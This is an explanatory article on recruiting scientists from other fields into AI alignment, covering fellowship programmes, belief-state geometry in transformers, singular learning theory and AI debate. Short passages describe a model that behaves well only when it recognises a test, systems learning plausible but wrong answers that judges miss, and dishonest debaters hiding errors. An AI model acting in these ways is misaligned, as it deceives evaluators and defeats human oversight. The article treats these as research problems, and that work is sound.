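# Recruiting researchers from biology, physics and social science into AI alignment

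## Why recruit from other fields, and through which programmes

AI alignment is the task of making AI systems reliably pursue what people intend. The UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI), a government research body, adds that these systems should stay under human oversight and work reliably where the stakes are high. Alignment is difficult because developers train a modern system's neural network on data and feedback instead of writing out its behaviour line by line, so they have to find out afterwards what it does. Good behaviour in today's tests also does not guarantee good behaviour from a more capable system in an unfamiliar setting.

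Many AI alignment researchers trained in computer science or mathematics. Some of them think the field should also recruit biologists, physicists, neuroscientists and social scientists, whose disciplines have long studied things that learn, adapt and pursue goals. The best-known attempt is a three-month fellowship called Principles of Intelligent Behavior in Biological and Social Systems (PIBBSS), which took its first fellows in 2022. The organisation behind it is now called Principles of Intelligence (PrincInt).

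The word "transfer" covers any use in alignment of a finding, a method or a general research skill learned in another field. Natural selection favoured humans who left many descendants, yet humans pursue plenty of goals that leave none, and alignment researchers take this finding as a warning that training can produce a system with goals other than those its trainers chose. Mechanism design, the study of rules that lead self-interested parties to a good outcome, is a method from economics. UK AISI's *Funding 60 projects to advance AI alignment research* describes a grant to Dirk Bergemann and Stephen Morris, economists at Yale and MIT, who are applying it to the control of AI. PrincInt reports that Jan Kirchner moved from neuroscience into alignment through PIBBSS and became a researcher at Anthropic. A move like his can succeed through general research skill, even if no fact about brains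 holds for neural networks.

A finding about animals or people is useful to alignment only if AI systems resemble those animals or people in the relevant respect. A theorem about incentives applies to AI agents as long as its assumptions hold for them. Good experimental habits are useful even without such a resemblance, but it is then unclear why the field should recruit neuroscientists in particular.

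### Why outside academics stayed away

David Krueger, an AI professor at the University of Montreal, told Transformer for its article *The perils of AI safety's insularity* that until recently most academics dismissed alignment as "very fringe". Naomi Saphra, who studies the inner workings of neural networks at Harvard, compared the suspicion to how people feel about "someone who's trying to recruit you to their religion". The field grew out of the writings of Eliezer Yudkowsky, who founded the Machine Intelligence Research Institute outside any university, and it developed its own donors, training programmes and places to publish. Many researchers post first on LessWrong, a forum of the rationalist community. To join the more selective AI Alignment Forum, newcomers have to win the trust of existing members, and a job in alignment is not enough.

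Some of this separation was deliberate. Marius Hobbhahn, who runs the research organisation Apollo, pointed out that even the fastest conferences take about three months to publish a paper, which is a long time in AI. Krueger heard less flattering reasons when he asked alignment researchers outside academia why they avoided the usual machine-learning venues. They told him that everyone they wanted to talk to already worked with them, that they did not know how to write papers for those venues, and that they were too busy.

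The separation has caused problems. Researchers on language processing complain that newcomers to interpretability, the study of what a neural network computes internally, reinvent existing methods. Another group of researchers, quoted in Transformer, compares studies of "scheming" AI to the ape-language research of fifty years ago, when a close-knit group of enthusiasts read too much into their animals' behaviour. These researchers take the risks seriously, and their warning applies a lesson from another discipline.

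The people Transformer quotes are nearly all computer scientists, so the article explains the field's distance from universities better than its distance from biology or sociology. Transformer's main funder, Coefficient Giving (formerly Open Philanthropy), is also a large funder of the community the article criticises, and PrincInt names Open Philanthropy among its own backers. Interest in the field has also grown. Saphra now calls safety a "super, super hot topic" among students, and applications to MATS, a programme that connects early-career researchers with alignment mentors, rose about twentyfold in three years. Recruiters can no longer justify a programme by saying that nobody outside the field has heard of alignment, so the better justification is that particular kinds of scholar still do not apply.

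### The argument in five premises

The case for recruiting them has five parts:

1. Natural and artificial intelligent systems share properties that matter for alignment.
2. Other fields know useful things about those properties.
3. Researchers can translate that knowledge to AI systems.
4. A programme can recruit the people who hold the knowledge and teach them enough about AI within months.
5. This uses scarce mentors and money better than recruiting people already trained in machine learning or mathematics.

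Anyone who hopes to import findings from other fields needs all five claims. Someone who only wants able people can drop the first three, but then has to defend the fifth without arguing that biologists or economists have special knowledge.

### What brains, ecosystems and AI systems have in common

The early case for the fellowship had to address AI systems that nobody had built yet. The fellowship's supporters took as their model *The Zoologist's Guide to the Galaxy*, in which the zoologist Arik Kershenbaum asks what life on other planets might be like. Kershenbaum has no aliens to observe, so he reasons from the constraints that natural selection places on living things. He argues that these constraints fix function far more tightly than form, because function depends less on the details of the environment. Birds, bats and insects have very different wings, but all of the wings must produce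 lift. A biologist can therefore say more about how aliens would behave than about how they would look.

By the same reasoning, a neural network and an ant colony may adapt, withstand damage, divide into modules or pursue goals in comparable ways, even if they are made of entirely different materials. But Kershenbaum can assume that natural selection also shaped his aliens, and that assumption doesn't carry over to AI systems. Engineers train them, largely on text and images that people made, and companies decide which ones to release. A lesson from biology should hold where the constraint comes from the task, such as having to act on incomplete information, but may well fail where it comes from hunger, reproduction or death.

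One project offered to the first fellows, for example, drew on ecology. Energy-rich ecosystems such as rainforests contain many species, a large number of which feed in fairly simple ways. Ecosystems with little energy contain fewer species, several of which are more generally intelligent about finding food. The project asked whether plentiful computing power would likewise favour many specialised AI services over a few general agents. Both settings involve competition for a limited resource, but a company can copy a trained model at almost no cost, and no species can do anything similar. Such a difference between the natural system and the AI system is called a disanalogy, and it can make a borrowed conclusion fail.

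The organisers of PIBBSS gave the same warning in their review of the first summer. They wanted to stay "vigilant about the disanalogies" between natural systems and possible AI designs, and they accepted that familiarity with machine learning is important for making progress. They also said they were sceptical of "interdisciplinary for the sake of it" and that a project has to rest on a specific research bet or a specific reason for finding the other field interesting. This is a sensible standard, and it reduces the first premise to the more modest claim that there are possible similarities between natural systems and AI, each of which has to be checked.

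People outside alignment also believe that natural and artificial intelligence are closely connected. The Kempner Institute, Harvard's centre for the study of intelligence, calls this a "bold premise" in *Announcing 2026 Kempner Post-Baccalaureate Scholars*. It argues that the next generation of AI will need the principles behind fast, flexible reasoning in brains. This claim is about making AI more capable, and it could be true without showing how to make AI do what people intend.

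Researchers also have less reason to rely on analogies to ants or rainforests than they did in 2022, because they can now test some claims on working systems. UK AISI points to small-scale experiments that already show signs of AI acting unpredictably or against its intended objectives. Analogies are still useful for reasoning about future systems and for deciding which experiments to run.

Marcelo Mattar, a psychologist and neuroscientist at New York University who advises UK AISI, says that cognitive science offers "essential insights into human intelligence" for guiding the development of aligned AI. PIBBSS's supporters looked for fields that had a long record of results and sound research habits but that alignment had so far neglected. One candidate is research on how people learn from reward. Psychologists and neuroscientists often model people and animals as reinforcement learners,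 which adjust their behaviour to collect more reward, and engineers train many AI systems in the same way. Cognitive scientists have preliminary evidence that this model fits poorly when people learn from others' approval and disapproval. Developers use human approval to train AI, so it would be useful to understand why the model fits poorly there.

Other fields often contribute open questions that matter to alignment. Evolutionary biologists, for example, have not settled why organisms withstand mutations and changes in their surroundings. One explanation is that robust designs are so numerous that a random search is likely to find them. Another is that selection favoured robustness because mutations and disturbances kept occurring. The answer matters to engineers who want AI systems that reliably accept correction, because the first explanation suggests that ordinary training might produce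 such systems by itself, while the second suggests that developers must train for the property.

Science of Intelligence, a Berlin research cluster that spans several of the relevant disciplines, more bluntly calls the understanding of intelligence "fragmented" and the disciplines' findings disconnected. Other fields therefore have no finished science of intelligence for alignment to adopt. The second premise is believable for particular results and models, and a recruiter who relies on it should be able to name them.

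### The PIBBSS fellowship

Even a good result from another field is hard to apply to alignment, because somebody has to know both fields in detail and notice where the comparison breaks down. Few people have the time to learn both, so PIBBSS pairs a fellow from the other field with a mentor from alignment. In the first year, the mentors proposed the projects. The organisers reasoned that an alignment researcher's willingness to spend a summer on an analogy was a rough sign of its worth, and that the mentor would catch comparisons that only looked deep. The weakness of this method is that it selects only projects that alignment researchers already find interesting.

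In *New Executive Team & Board*, Nora Ammann says she co-founded PIBBSS in 2021 and led it until she left for a programme on safeguarded AI at ARIA, a British government research funder. Lucas Teixeira and Dušan Nešić then took over together. Teixeira leads the research, and Nešić continues to run operations, as he had for about two years. The original PIBBSS announcement invited applicants from evolutionary biology, ecology, neuroscience, linguistics, sociology, political economy, legal theory, statistical mechanics and media studies, among others. A grant from the Long-Term Future Fund paid for the programme.

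Twenty fellows and fourteen mentors took part in the PIBBSS fellowship in 2022. About five of the fellows came from philosophy, four from physics and the study of complex systems, four from neuroscience and cognitive science, and three from biology. The rest were economists, a chemist and a computational social scientist. They spent six weeks in a reading group on AI risk before the twelve-week fellowship began. During the summer they received $3,000 a month, met at retreats near Oxford and Prague, heard outside speakers roughly every two weeks and had weekly check-ins. About 50 people had held fellowships by 2024, according to a later PIBBSS hiring notice.

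Three months is short for research in an unfamiliar field, and at the start of 2024 the organisation added an affiliate programme. The PIBBSS call for affiliates offered $5,000 a month for at least six months, with quarterly retreats and progress reports. Affiliates directed their own work and needed a strong prior understanding of AI risk, so the programme was more a second step for people already in the field than a way into it. PrincInt's *Affiliate Program* later offered $6,000 to $10,000 a month and no longer required previous experience in AI safety, but by early 2026 the organisation was no longer actively enrolling affiliates.

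The fellowship has kept its old name under the new organisation. PrincInt advertised the summer 2026 cohort in London at $4,000 a month plus help with housing. The first winter cohort, for about 20 researchers, runs in Cape Town from November 2026 to February 2027. Fellows there receive $3,000 a month, accommodation, a return flight and office meals on working days. The PIBBSS call for Cape Town is aimed at doctoral and postdoctoral researchers, but anyone with comparable experience can apply. Applicants no longer need a project in mind, because the organisers develop one with them during the interviews. By the time of that call, more than 73 alumni had gone on to work in government, AI safety laboratories, universities or independent research, though this count does not show how many would have done so without the fellowship.

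The Cape Town call still names ecology, linguistics and political theory, but it now lists mathematics first. PrincInt has also partnered with the Fields Institute, a mathematical institute in Toronto, to offer two-year postdoctoral posts at the institute's Centre for Mathematical AI, paying 70,000 to 90,000 Canadian dollars a year. The postdocs work on the mathematical foundations of interpretability, including renormalisation, a technique from physics for describing a system at coarser and coarser scales. The case for these posts depends on whether a method works on neural networks, and hardly at all on whether neural networks resemble living things.

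### Other programmes

Iliad, which also organises a conference on theoretical alignment research, recruits for mathematical ability. In *Announcing*, Iliad offered two programmes in London for 2026, both of which grew out of a pilot residency with PIBBSS. The Iliad Intensive is a month of teaching on learning theory, interpretability and agent foundations, the theoretical study of goals, agency and optimisation. The Iliad Fellowship, which PrincInt helps to run, provides three months of mentored research. Iliad selects Intensive participants for excellence in mathematics, theoretical physics or theoretical computer science, and good performance there can lead to the Fellowship. The Intensive addresses the fourth premise directly by teaching alignment to people who already know the mathematics before Iliad asks them for research.

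The Cooperative AI Foundation organises its work around a subject, the behaviour of AI systems that must cooperate with each other and with people. In 2025 it paid for a track of up to six places within the PIBBSS fellowship. It then supported a separate three-month fellowship in Cape Town, run by AI Safety South Africa, a local organisation, on the PIBBSS model with PrincInt as a partner. Ten fellows finished in April 2026, and the organisers had accepted about one applicant in a hundred, according to the Cooperative AI Foundation's *Africa's First Cooperative AI Fellowship Draws to a Successful Close*. One pair of fellows built a tool to explore whether AI agents can represent people's views faithfully in a group deliberation. The acceptance rate bears on the fifth premise because it shows that a shortage of applicants did not keep the cohort small, although it does not show how many of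 those turned away were capable of the work.

UK AISI's Alignment Project, which began in July 2025, is much larger and leaves established academics where they are. Its organisers drew up their agenda, UK AISI's *Our priority research areas*, as a set of questions for separate disciplines, so that an economist or a complexity theorist could go straight to the relevant part. UK AISI also said that it had deliberately chosen areas which the AI safety community underrates. A Canadian partner's call for proposals, CIFAR's *Fonds d'alignement* (2025), lists the eleven areas:

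- information theory and cryptography
- complexity theory
- economic theory and game theory
- probabilistic methods
- learning theory
- evaluation and guarantees in reinforcement learning
- cognitive science
- interpretability
- the design and evaluation of benchmarks
- methods for post-training and for eliciting what a model can do
- empirical work on monitoring AI systems and on red-teaming, the deliberate search for their failures

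Cognitive science and economics are the only fields on this list that study minds or societies. Biology and physics have no heading of their own, although Eva Silverstein and Surya Ganguli of Stanford won a grant for an optimiser (the procedure that adjusts a network during training) whose behaviour follows a known probability distribution. The project's organisers mostly want methods from other fields. In *Economic Theory and Game Theory*, for example, UK AISI asks for tools that describe the incentives of strategic AI agents and the equilibria they would settle into. The project is therefore good evidence that a government and its partners think outsiders can help, but much weaker evidence that natural and artificial intelligence are alike.

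UK AISI received more than 800 applications from 466 institutions in 42 countries, shortlisted 101 and funded 60. New partners raised the total funding from over £15 million to £27 million, of which OpenAI gave £5.6 million. Grants ranged from £50,000 to £1 million, and recipients could also get computing resources and advice from UK AISI's alignment researchers. UK AISI's *The Alignment Project* states that applications are closed and that a similar programme in 2026 is unlikely, though the institute expects to offer other academic grants.

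Several members of the team that ran the project, including UK AISI's chief scientist Geoffrey Irving, have since founded Resolution, a nonprofit for theoretical and automated alignment research, with the research group Timaeus. They hope to employ 40 to 80 people within two years. They consider the shortage of experienced researchers one of the field's bottlenecks, and they do not currently plan to hire early-career researchers who would need substantial mentorship. They acknowledge that this may reduce opportunities for such researchers, and that their own hiring may worsen the shortage.

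## Physics and neuroscience methods applied to neural networks

The third premise, that researchers can translate outside knowledge to AI systems, is easiest to test with methods, because a method can work on a neural network that is nothing like a living thing. The best-developed case is computational mechanics, a branch of physics that grew out of research on the limits of prediction in chaotic systems. Adam Shai, a neuroscientist, and Paul Riechers, who works on the physics of information (MATS, *Paul Riechers, Adam Shai*), applied it to transformers, the type of neural network behind today's language models. PIBBSS supported their early work, and they founded a research organisation, Simplex, to develop it.

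### What a good predictor has to track

Language models learn mainly by predicting the next token, which is a word or part of a word. Computational mechanics studies what any predictor must keep track of to do this as well as possible. A simple example is predicting the output of a hidden Markov model, a source that moves at random between a few hidden states and emits a token at each step. An observer who sees only the tokens has to infer the current state, even if they know all the source's probabilities. The best they can do is assign a probability to each state, and this set of probabilities is called the belief state. "Belief" is a technical term here and does not imply that a network thinks.

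When a token x arrives, the observer updates the belief by Bayes' rule:

new belief = ηT(x) / (ηT(x)·1)

Here η is the current belief, a row of probabilities. T(x) is a table that gives, for each pair of states, the probability that the source moves from the first to the second and emits x. 1 is a column of ones, so the denominator adds up the entries of ηT(x). That sum is the probability of seeing x, and dividing by it makes the new probabilities add up to one.

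Shai, Marzen and colleagues (2024), in *Transformers Represent Belief State Geometry in their Residual Stream*, worked mainly with a source called Mess3, which has three states and three letters, A, B and C. At each step their version stays in its state with probability 0.90 and moves to each of the others with probability 0.05. The state it arrives in then emits its own letter with probability 0.85 and each of the other letters with probability 0.075. Multiplying these probabilities gives the table for the letter A:

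| Starting state | Ends in state 1 | Ends in state 2 | Ends in state 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.765 | 0.00375 | 0.00375 |
| 2 | 0.0425 | 0.0675 | 0.00375 |
| 3 | 0.0425 | 0.00375 | 0.0675 |

Suppose the observer starts with no idea which state the source is in, so each has probability 1/3. If the first letter is A, multiplying this belief by the table gives (0.283, 0.025, 0.025). Dividing by the total, 0.333, gives a new belief of (0.85, 0.075, 0.075). A second A changes the belief to about (0.975, 0.013, 0.013). If a B follows, the belief becomes about (0.54, 0.42, 0.04), because the B could be a stray letter from state 1 or the first sign of a move to state 2.

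Since the three probabilities add to one, every belief is a point in a triangle whose corners stand for certainty about one state. Each letter maps the whole triangle onto a smaller, distorted copy closer to that letter's corner, and each further letter does the same to every copy. A plot of all the beliefs an observer can reach is therefore a fractal, a pattern that repeats at ever smaller scales. The fractal is a demanding test because nothing in a string such as ABABCAB looks like it.

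### Finding the fractal in a trained network

A transformer stores its working information in the residual stream, a list of numbers at each position in the text. Every layer adds its results to this list. Shai and colleagues trained a small transformer, with four layers and 64 numbers in its residual stream, to predict Mess3 letters without ever giving it the hidden states or the beliefs. They then fed it every possible input, calculated the correct belief for each, and used linear regression to find the plane in the 64-dimensional space that best matched those beliefs. The points in that plane formed the predicted fractal.

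Regression on so many numbers can produce patterns that are not there, so the team ran several controls. When they kept the fractal but shuffled which belief belonged to which input, the fitted points collapsed into the centre of the triangle. A regression fitted to a fifth of the data still worked on the rest. The fractal also emerged gradually during training, so it did not simply come from the network's design.

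The Mess3 result has one other possible explanation. The belief states for Mess3 correspond exactly to the probabilities of the next letter, so a network that stored only those probabilities would show the same fractal. The team therefore trained another transformer on a source that emits two random bits and then a third that depends on whether the first two differ. This source has 36 possible belief states, many of which give the same prediction for the next bit. Distances between belief states explained 95% of the variation in distances between the network's activations, while distances between next-bit predictions explained only 31%. The network had kept information that was useful only for predicting later bits. But this geometry appeared only when the team combined the activations from all the layers.

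A transformer can solve the two-bit task perfectly without arranging the beliefs in this linear way, as Rick Goldstein showed by setting its weights by hand in a hackathon that PIBBSS, Simplex and Apart hosted. The 2024 experiments did not show that the trained networks use the beliefs to make predictions. The sources had at most five hidden states and three distinct tokens, whereas a language model handles tens of thousands of tokens.

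### How attention approximates Bayes' rule

Bayesian updating processes tokens one at a time, but a transformer's attention mechanism combines information from all earlier positions at once. In *Constrained Belief Updates Explain Geometric Structures in Transformer Representations*, Piotrowski, Riechers and colleagues (2025) calculated the belief a network would reach if it could only add up a separate correction from each earlier token. For Mess3, the correction from a token n steps back should shrink in proportion to (1 − 3x)ⁿ, where x is the probability of moving to each of the other states. With x = 0.15, a token's influence is multiplied by 0.55 for each further step back.

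Attention in the trained network followed this pattern closely. Just after the attention step, the activations formed a different fractal, close to the one that the constrained formula predicts, and the next part of the network transformed it into the full belief geometry. The team also predicted a failure when x is greater than 1/3. The factor 1 − 3x is then negative, so the corrections should alternate in sign, but attention weights cannot be negative. In this case, a transformer with one attention head did learn an incomplete geometry and made worse predictions, and adding a second head fixed the problem. The fit was less exact at some settings of the source, but a theory from physics had predicted details of a network's internal workings that interpretability researchers usually have to discover by inspection.

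Simplex (2025) extended the approach to training data that mixes several sources, where a predictor has to infer both which source is active and what state it is in. In one experiment, a network was trained on tosses of 29 coins with different biases. When it was then given tosses of a fair coin, its predictions got worse before they got better, as the theory implied, because an early run of heads or tails looked like evidence of a biased coin. Simplex compares the sources to the personas in a language model's training text and suggests that a prompt shifts the model's beliefs about which persona is writing.

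This is hard to scale up because the number of dimensions can grow exponentially with the number of hidden parts in the data. Shai, Amdahl-Culleton and colleagues (2026), in *Transformers learn factored representations*, trained a network on a single stream of tokens that combined five independent sources. A joint description of all five needs 242 dimensions, but keeping a separate belief about each needs only 10, and the trained network used about 10. Networks favoured separate beliefs early in training even when the sources were not independent and separating them made predictions worse. Ehrlich, Baltieri and colleagues (2026), in *Beliefs in feedback*, found that a network also kept separate beliefs about two simulated agents that respond to each other. When they replaced its belief about one agent with a belief from another sequence, its predictions moved about 98% of the way to what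 the new belief implied. This replacement did not work well for some other pairs of agents.

### Tests on large language models

All these networks were small and had trained on artificial data. In *Large Language Models Develop Belief State Geometry In-Context*, Balcells, Lee and colleagues (2026) gave six openly available language models long strings of letters generated by 40 hidden Markov models. They designed 30 of these sources for the study, so those 30 are unlikely to have appeared in the models' training data. A linear regression recovered the correct beliefs from every language model's activations, and the best fit explained 83% to 99% of the variation, depending on the model and the source. Inserting a different belief changed the models' predictions to match it, while inserting a random one did not. The team had chosen sources with little randomness that the models already predicted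 well, so the result may not hold for other sources.

In *Extracting Algorithms in Pre-trained LLMs*, Dai, Gao and colleagues (2026) compared 12 language models with several known prediction methods on 75 hidden Markov models, then examined one of the language models internally. They concluded that such models do not carry out optimal Bayesian inference, but approximate it with a learned summary of the last few tokens. In another model, OLMo-2-1B, they could read off the correct belief accurately, but altering it had no effect on the model's predictions, so a network can contain information that it doesn't use.

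The two studies conflict less than their conclusions suggest. The main model that Balcells and colleagues examined typically predicted about as well as a method that looks at only the last three to five tokens, as Dai and colleagues would expect. But its activations contained more information about the beliefs than its predictions reflected. Balcells and colleagues also acknowledge that their interventions may have worked by changing the next-token probabilities, which form part of any belief. Belief geometry therefore appears in large language models, but how much they rely on it is still uncertain.

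Ordinary text is harder still, because nobody knows what its hidden states are. *Finding Belief Geometries with Sparse Autoencoders* (Levinson, 2026), which was supported by Simplex, describes a search for triangles and similar shapes in Google's language model Gemma-2-9B. Levinson used a sparse autoencoder, a second network that breaks activations down into many features, only a few of which are active at once. Of 13 promising groups of features, five passed at least one test of whether a point's position in the shape predicted the next token better than any single feature could. None of the three random groups passed. Only one group also produced convincing results when Levinson used it to steer the model. Its corners seemed to stand for writing in the first, second and third person, but the model used to judge the results could not reliably recognise the second-person corner. Levinson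 calls the evidence preliminary.

### What this has done for alignment

None of these experiments tested whether an AI system does what people intend, so their contribution to alignment is still indirect. In a funding appeal on Manifund, a site where donors support projects, Simplex argued that existing interpretability methods lack a principled basis and are not good enough to control or monitor AI. A theory that links training data to a model's internals and behaviour could supply that basis. UK AISI's Alignment Project found the case strong enough to help fund the study by Balcells and colleagues.

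A LessWrong post, *belief manifolds and how to steer along them*, suggests a more direct use, which is to detect and change a model's belief about whether it is being tested. A model that behaves well only when it recognises a test could pass every safety evaluation, so a reliable way to read this belief would be valuable. But researchers have no formula for what this belief should be, whereas in the experiments with hidden Markov models they could calculate the correct belief for every input and look for it. A better understanding of how networks predict could also help developers make AI more capable, whether or not it makes AI safer.

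Computational mechanics therefore supports the third premise. It transferred to neural networks largely because the theory applies to anything that predicts well, so Shai and Riechers did not have to assume that transformers resemble brains. The remaining mismatch is that real language models are not optimal predictors.

### Singular learning theory

Singular learning theory comes from Bayesian statistics and deals with models in which many different parameter settings produce the same behaviour. Suppose a model with parameters a and b predicts y = abx, and the right answer is always zero. Any setting with a = 0 or b = 0 is then perfect, so the best settings form two crossing lines instead of a single point. Statisticians call such places singular, or degenerate. The theory's central formula, due to Sumio Watanabe, gives each region of settings a score of roughly nL + λ log n, where n is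 the number of data points, L is the average error at the region's best setting, and λ is smaller where the region is more degenerate. A Bayesian learner assigns more probability to regions with lower scores, and therefore to the more degenerate of two equally accurate solutions.

Engineers train neural networks with stochastic gradient descent (SGD), which adjusts a single setting of the parameters in small, noisy steps, rather than in this Bayesian way. In the 2023 PIBBSS fellowship, Guillaume Corlouer tested how much this difference matters, using simulated models with one or two parameters. Nora Ammann and Dušan Nešić report in their review of that summer that SGD agreed with the theory when it moved from a regular region to a singular one. The two appeared to be in tension when SGD got stuck in a singular region, which made it much less likely to move on to another. Corlouer's write-up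 is titled *Degeneracies are sticky for SGD*.

The mismatch may be smaller late in training. *Almost Bayesian* (Hennick and De Baerdemacker, 2026) uses the theory to show that, under reasonable training settings, if SGD settles down within a region, its long-run behaviour there is effectively a modified version of the Bayesian answer. Singular learning theory has also attracted mathematicians such as Yevgeny Liokumovich, an assistant professor at the University of Toronto, who derived further terms of Watanabe's formula as a fellow in 2024. His result holds for the statistical theory regardless of how real networks behave, but its value to alignment depends on the link to SGD that Corlouer was testing.

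### Methods from neuroscience

Neuroscientists who study population geometry treat the joint activity of many neurons as a point in a space with one dimension per neuron, and examine the shapes these points form. The same procedure works on artificial neurons, and Nischal Mainali tried it on language models in the 2023 fellowship. An anonymous fellow from that year reported learning that methods from computational neuroscience "don't import one-to-one" and that some may be of no use in interpretability, but still thought population geometry was a good candidate to add to the field's methods. Simplex's fractals are also shapes formed by the joint activity of many neurons, but the researchers knew from theory which shape to look for.

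The classic objection to borrowing from neuroscience comes from a 2017 paper by Eric Jonas and Konrad Kording, *Could a Neuroscientist Understand a Microprocessor?* They applied standard neuroscience analyses to a simulated computer chip while it ran three video games. No transistor on the chip is specialised for a particular game, but disabling some individual transistors stopped one game and not the others, so a researcher could wrongly conclude that those transistors were specialised for that game. The analyses found plenty of structure but did not explain how the chip processes information, although engineers understand this completely.

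Interpretability researchers have a large advantage over people who study brains, because they can record every activation in a network and alter any of them. But this access isn't always enough. Jonas and Kording had the same access to their simulated chip, and the clear patterns they found revealed little about how it worked. Access is more useful when researchers also have a precise prediction to test, as Piotrowski and colleagues did when they worked out that one attention head would not be enough. In the OLMo result, too, a clear pattern revealed little about how the system worked. Neuroscientists have long argued over whether finding information in neural activity shows that the brain uses it, and their caution about this may be as useful to interpretability as any of their techniques.

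### Matthew Clarke and sparse autoencoders

With Matthew Clarke's project, it is harder to tell whether he drew on a method from his earlier work or on general skill. Clarke wrote his doctorate at Cambridge on using computational network models to find better drug combinations for breast cancer, then worked at University College London on predicting how cancers evolve resistance to treatment. In the 2024 fellowship he studied sparse autoencoders. Researchers often interpret a sparse autoencoder's features one by one, as if each appeared independently. Clarke found that the features' co-occurrence is heavy-tailed, meaning a small number of combinations appear far more often than they would if the features were independent.

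Clarke explains in *SAE Latent Co-occurrence* that sparse autoencoder features form clusters that work together, for instance to resolve ambiguous language. Clarke adds that most features can still be interpreted on their own, and that the clusters become smaller and rarer in larger autoencoders, so the effect may be mainly a problem of small autoencoders with coarse features.

Clarke's project is good evidence that a biomedical researcher can contribute to interpretability within a few months, but it provides little evidence that a method from biology transferred to the field. His training may have led him to examine combinations of features, since cancer biologists also study networks of parts that act together. But counting which features appear together requires no knowledge of cancer, and a computer scientist could have done the same analysis. PIBBSS credits his scientific background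 with bringing "valuable methodological rigor", which is a general research skill.

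## What biology, social science and law have contributed

Physics and neuroscience supplied methods for looking inside neural networks. Social scientists study people, who matter to alignment because developers train AI systems on human judgements. The best-known call to recruit them is *AI Safety Needs Social Scientists* (2019), which Geoffrey Irving and Amanda Askell wrote while working at OpenAI.

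### Human error as an alignment problem

Irving and Askell assume that human values are too complicated to write down as rules. Developers can instead ask people which of two actions or answers is better, train a model to predict their replies, and then train an AI system to choose what the model predicts people would prefer. If people always answered correctly, only the machine learning problem would remain. But people have biases, lack specialist knowledge and cannot follow very long calculations. A system trained on their judgements may learn to give answers that sound right but are wrong in ways its judges miss. This can happen without any intention to deceive, because the system may have no standard of truth apart from the answers people prefer.

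Debate is a training method meant to get better judgements from the same people. Two AI systems argue for different answers, and a human judge decides which one gave the most true and useful information. Developers train both systems to win, hoping that the best way to win is to tell the truth.

In Irving and Askell's example, someone asks two systems where to go on holiday. One answers Alaska and the other Bali. The first objects that the person's passport won't arrive in time for Bali, the second replies that an expedited passport takes only two weeks, and the first has nothing to add, so Bali wins. The judge has heard only one of many possible arguments, but if the first system is good at predicting which arguments will succeed, its choice of the passport objection suggests that its other objections would have failed too.

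Whether debate works depends on the judge. Someone who drops a bias once it has been pointed out will reach better answers than they could alone, while someone who likes to hear the bias confirmed will reward the system that appeals to it. Irving and Askell therefore guessed that debate works when judges are above some threshold of ability and fails when they are below it. They called this only an intuition, and they did not know whether most people are above the threshold.

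AI systems in 2019 could not debate in ordinary language, so Irving and Askell proposed that people play the debaters as well as the judge. They had already tried this informally. In one game, two debaters saw a photograph of a cat or a dog and argued about which it was, while the judge saw only one or two pixels. The honest debater usually won, but a judge could ruin the game by giving each debater 15 seconds to list details of the picture, because people find it hard to lie that fast. An AI system might not have that difficulty. In another debate, on theoretical computer science, even the judge who was in the room believed the liar. The judge had misunderstood the question, and the honest debater never found out. In a second debate, where the judge could ask questions throughout, all the judges identified the honest debater.

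Psychologists have long experience designing experiments that avoid such mistakes. Irving and Askell wanted this skill more than any particular finding about the mind.

### What the debate experiments found

Beth Barnes and Paul Christiano continued the human debates at OpenAI and in 2020 described the obfuscated-arguments problem. A dishonest debater can build an argument from many plausible steps, at least one of which is wrong, without either side knowing which. The honest debater may be sure that the conclusion is false but unable to show where the mistake is. To the judge, this looks the same as a sound argument. Training the judge would not solve the problem, since nobody in the debate can find the error.

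The most developed response came from complexity theory. In *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (2025), Jonah Brown-Cohen, Irving and Georgios Piliouras proposed a debate format in which one system breaks a claim into smaller claims and the other estimates how likely each is to be true. They proved that an honest system can win without much more computation than its opponent if the answer does not depend on tiny changes in those estimates.

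Experiments in which people judge debates have given mixed but improving results. Parrish, Trivedi, Perez and colleagues (2022) found that reading one argument for each side did not help people answer hard questions about a text. Longer debates between people worked better in *Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts*, by Michael, Mahdi, Rein and colleagues (2023). The judges, who could not read the story in question, were right 84% of the time after a debate, compared with 74% after hearing a single expert who might be arguing for the wrong answer. Khan, Hughes, Valentine and colleagues (2024) used language models as the debaters, and human judges were right 88% of the time, compared with 60% without any help. In 2025 Salman Rahman and colleagues found that people judged disputed factual claims, such as claims about COVID-19, more accurately after a debate between AI systems than after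 advice from a single system.

The reading experiments gave debaters a text that the judges could not see, and let them prove that their quotations were genuine. Debate therefore helps when the judge lacks information that the debaters can show. It is less certain that debate helps when the judge could read everything and still not understand it, which was Irving and Askell's main worry.

### Vael Gates's reply

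Vael Gates (2022), in *Social scientists interested in AI safety should consider doing direct technical AI safety research*, argued that Irving and Askell's paper described perhaps zero to two jobs a year, for quantitative cognitive scientists with roughly a doctorate who could program and already knew some machine learning. Many readers had taken the paper's title to mean that alignment had jobs for social scientists of every kind. Gates was close to the ideal candidate, having a doctorate in computational cognitive science and having run an experiment with thousands of people. Someone who had applied for such a job at DeepMind told Gates that the early stages of the hiring process covered neural networks, coding and algorithms, but not research with human subjects.

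Gates wanted social scientists to do technical or theoretical alignment research if they could. Those who could not might study the field itself, for example by surveying AI researchers, but Gates doubted that this work had room for many more people. For the rest, Gates suggested policy and governance, operations, support roles such as coaching, or community building, which was Gates's favourite. Gates gave the same advice to neuroscientists without a computational background. Gates thought that people from mathematics and physics, and perhaps philosophers and theoretical economists, could contribute without knowing AI first.

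Gates was glad that PIBBSS looked for mathematically inclined people who happened to be in social science, but leaned towards recruiting directly from mathematics and theory. Gates reasoned that if social science backgrounds were an advantage, more of the best alignment researchers would have them. This is weak evidence, because a field that has attracted few social scientists will have few among its best researchers even if those few do well. Gates's other reason was that people whose main interests are close to the core of the problem will probably do better work on it.

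Gates's favorite criticism was that the post "conflates job security with true demand", since alignment might need a hundred social scientists even if nobody has offered to pay them. One commenter thought the field could absorb more than 5,000 over thirty years. Another, who had worked on AI safety projects for the UK government, found the sociologists on those teams "massively useful" for law and policy.

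UK AISI's Alignment Project has since included cognitive science and economic theory, which shows more demand for some social scientists than Gates saw in 2022. But it mostly funds academics who keep their university posts, and it favours the quantitative fields, as Gates would have expected. The case for recruiting from the rest of social science still depends mainly on governance.

### Cooperation among language models

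Aron Vallinder's project, which PIBBSS helped to fund, took its questions from research on how human cooperation evolved. People often help strangers who will never be able to repay them. One explanation is indirect reciprocity, in which helping someone earns a good reputation, which then attracts help from others. In *Cultural Evolution of Cooperation among LLM Agents*, Vallinder and Hughes (2024) tested whether groups of language models would develop something similar.

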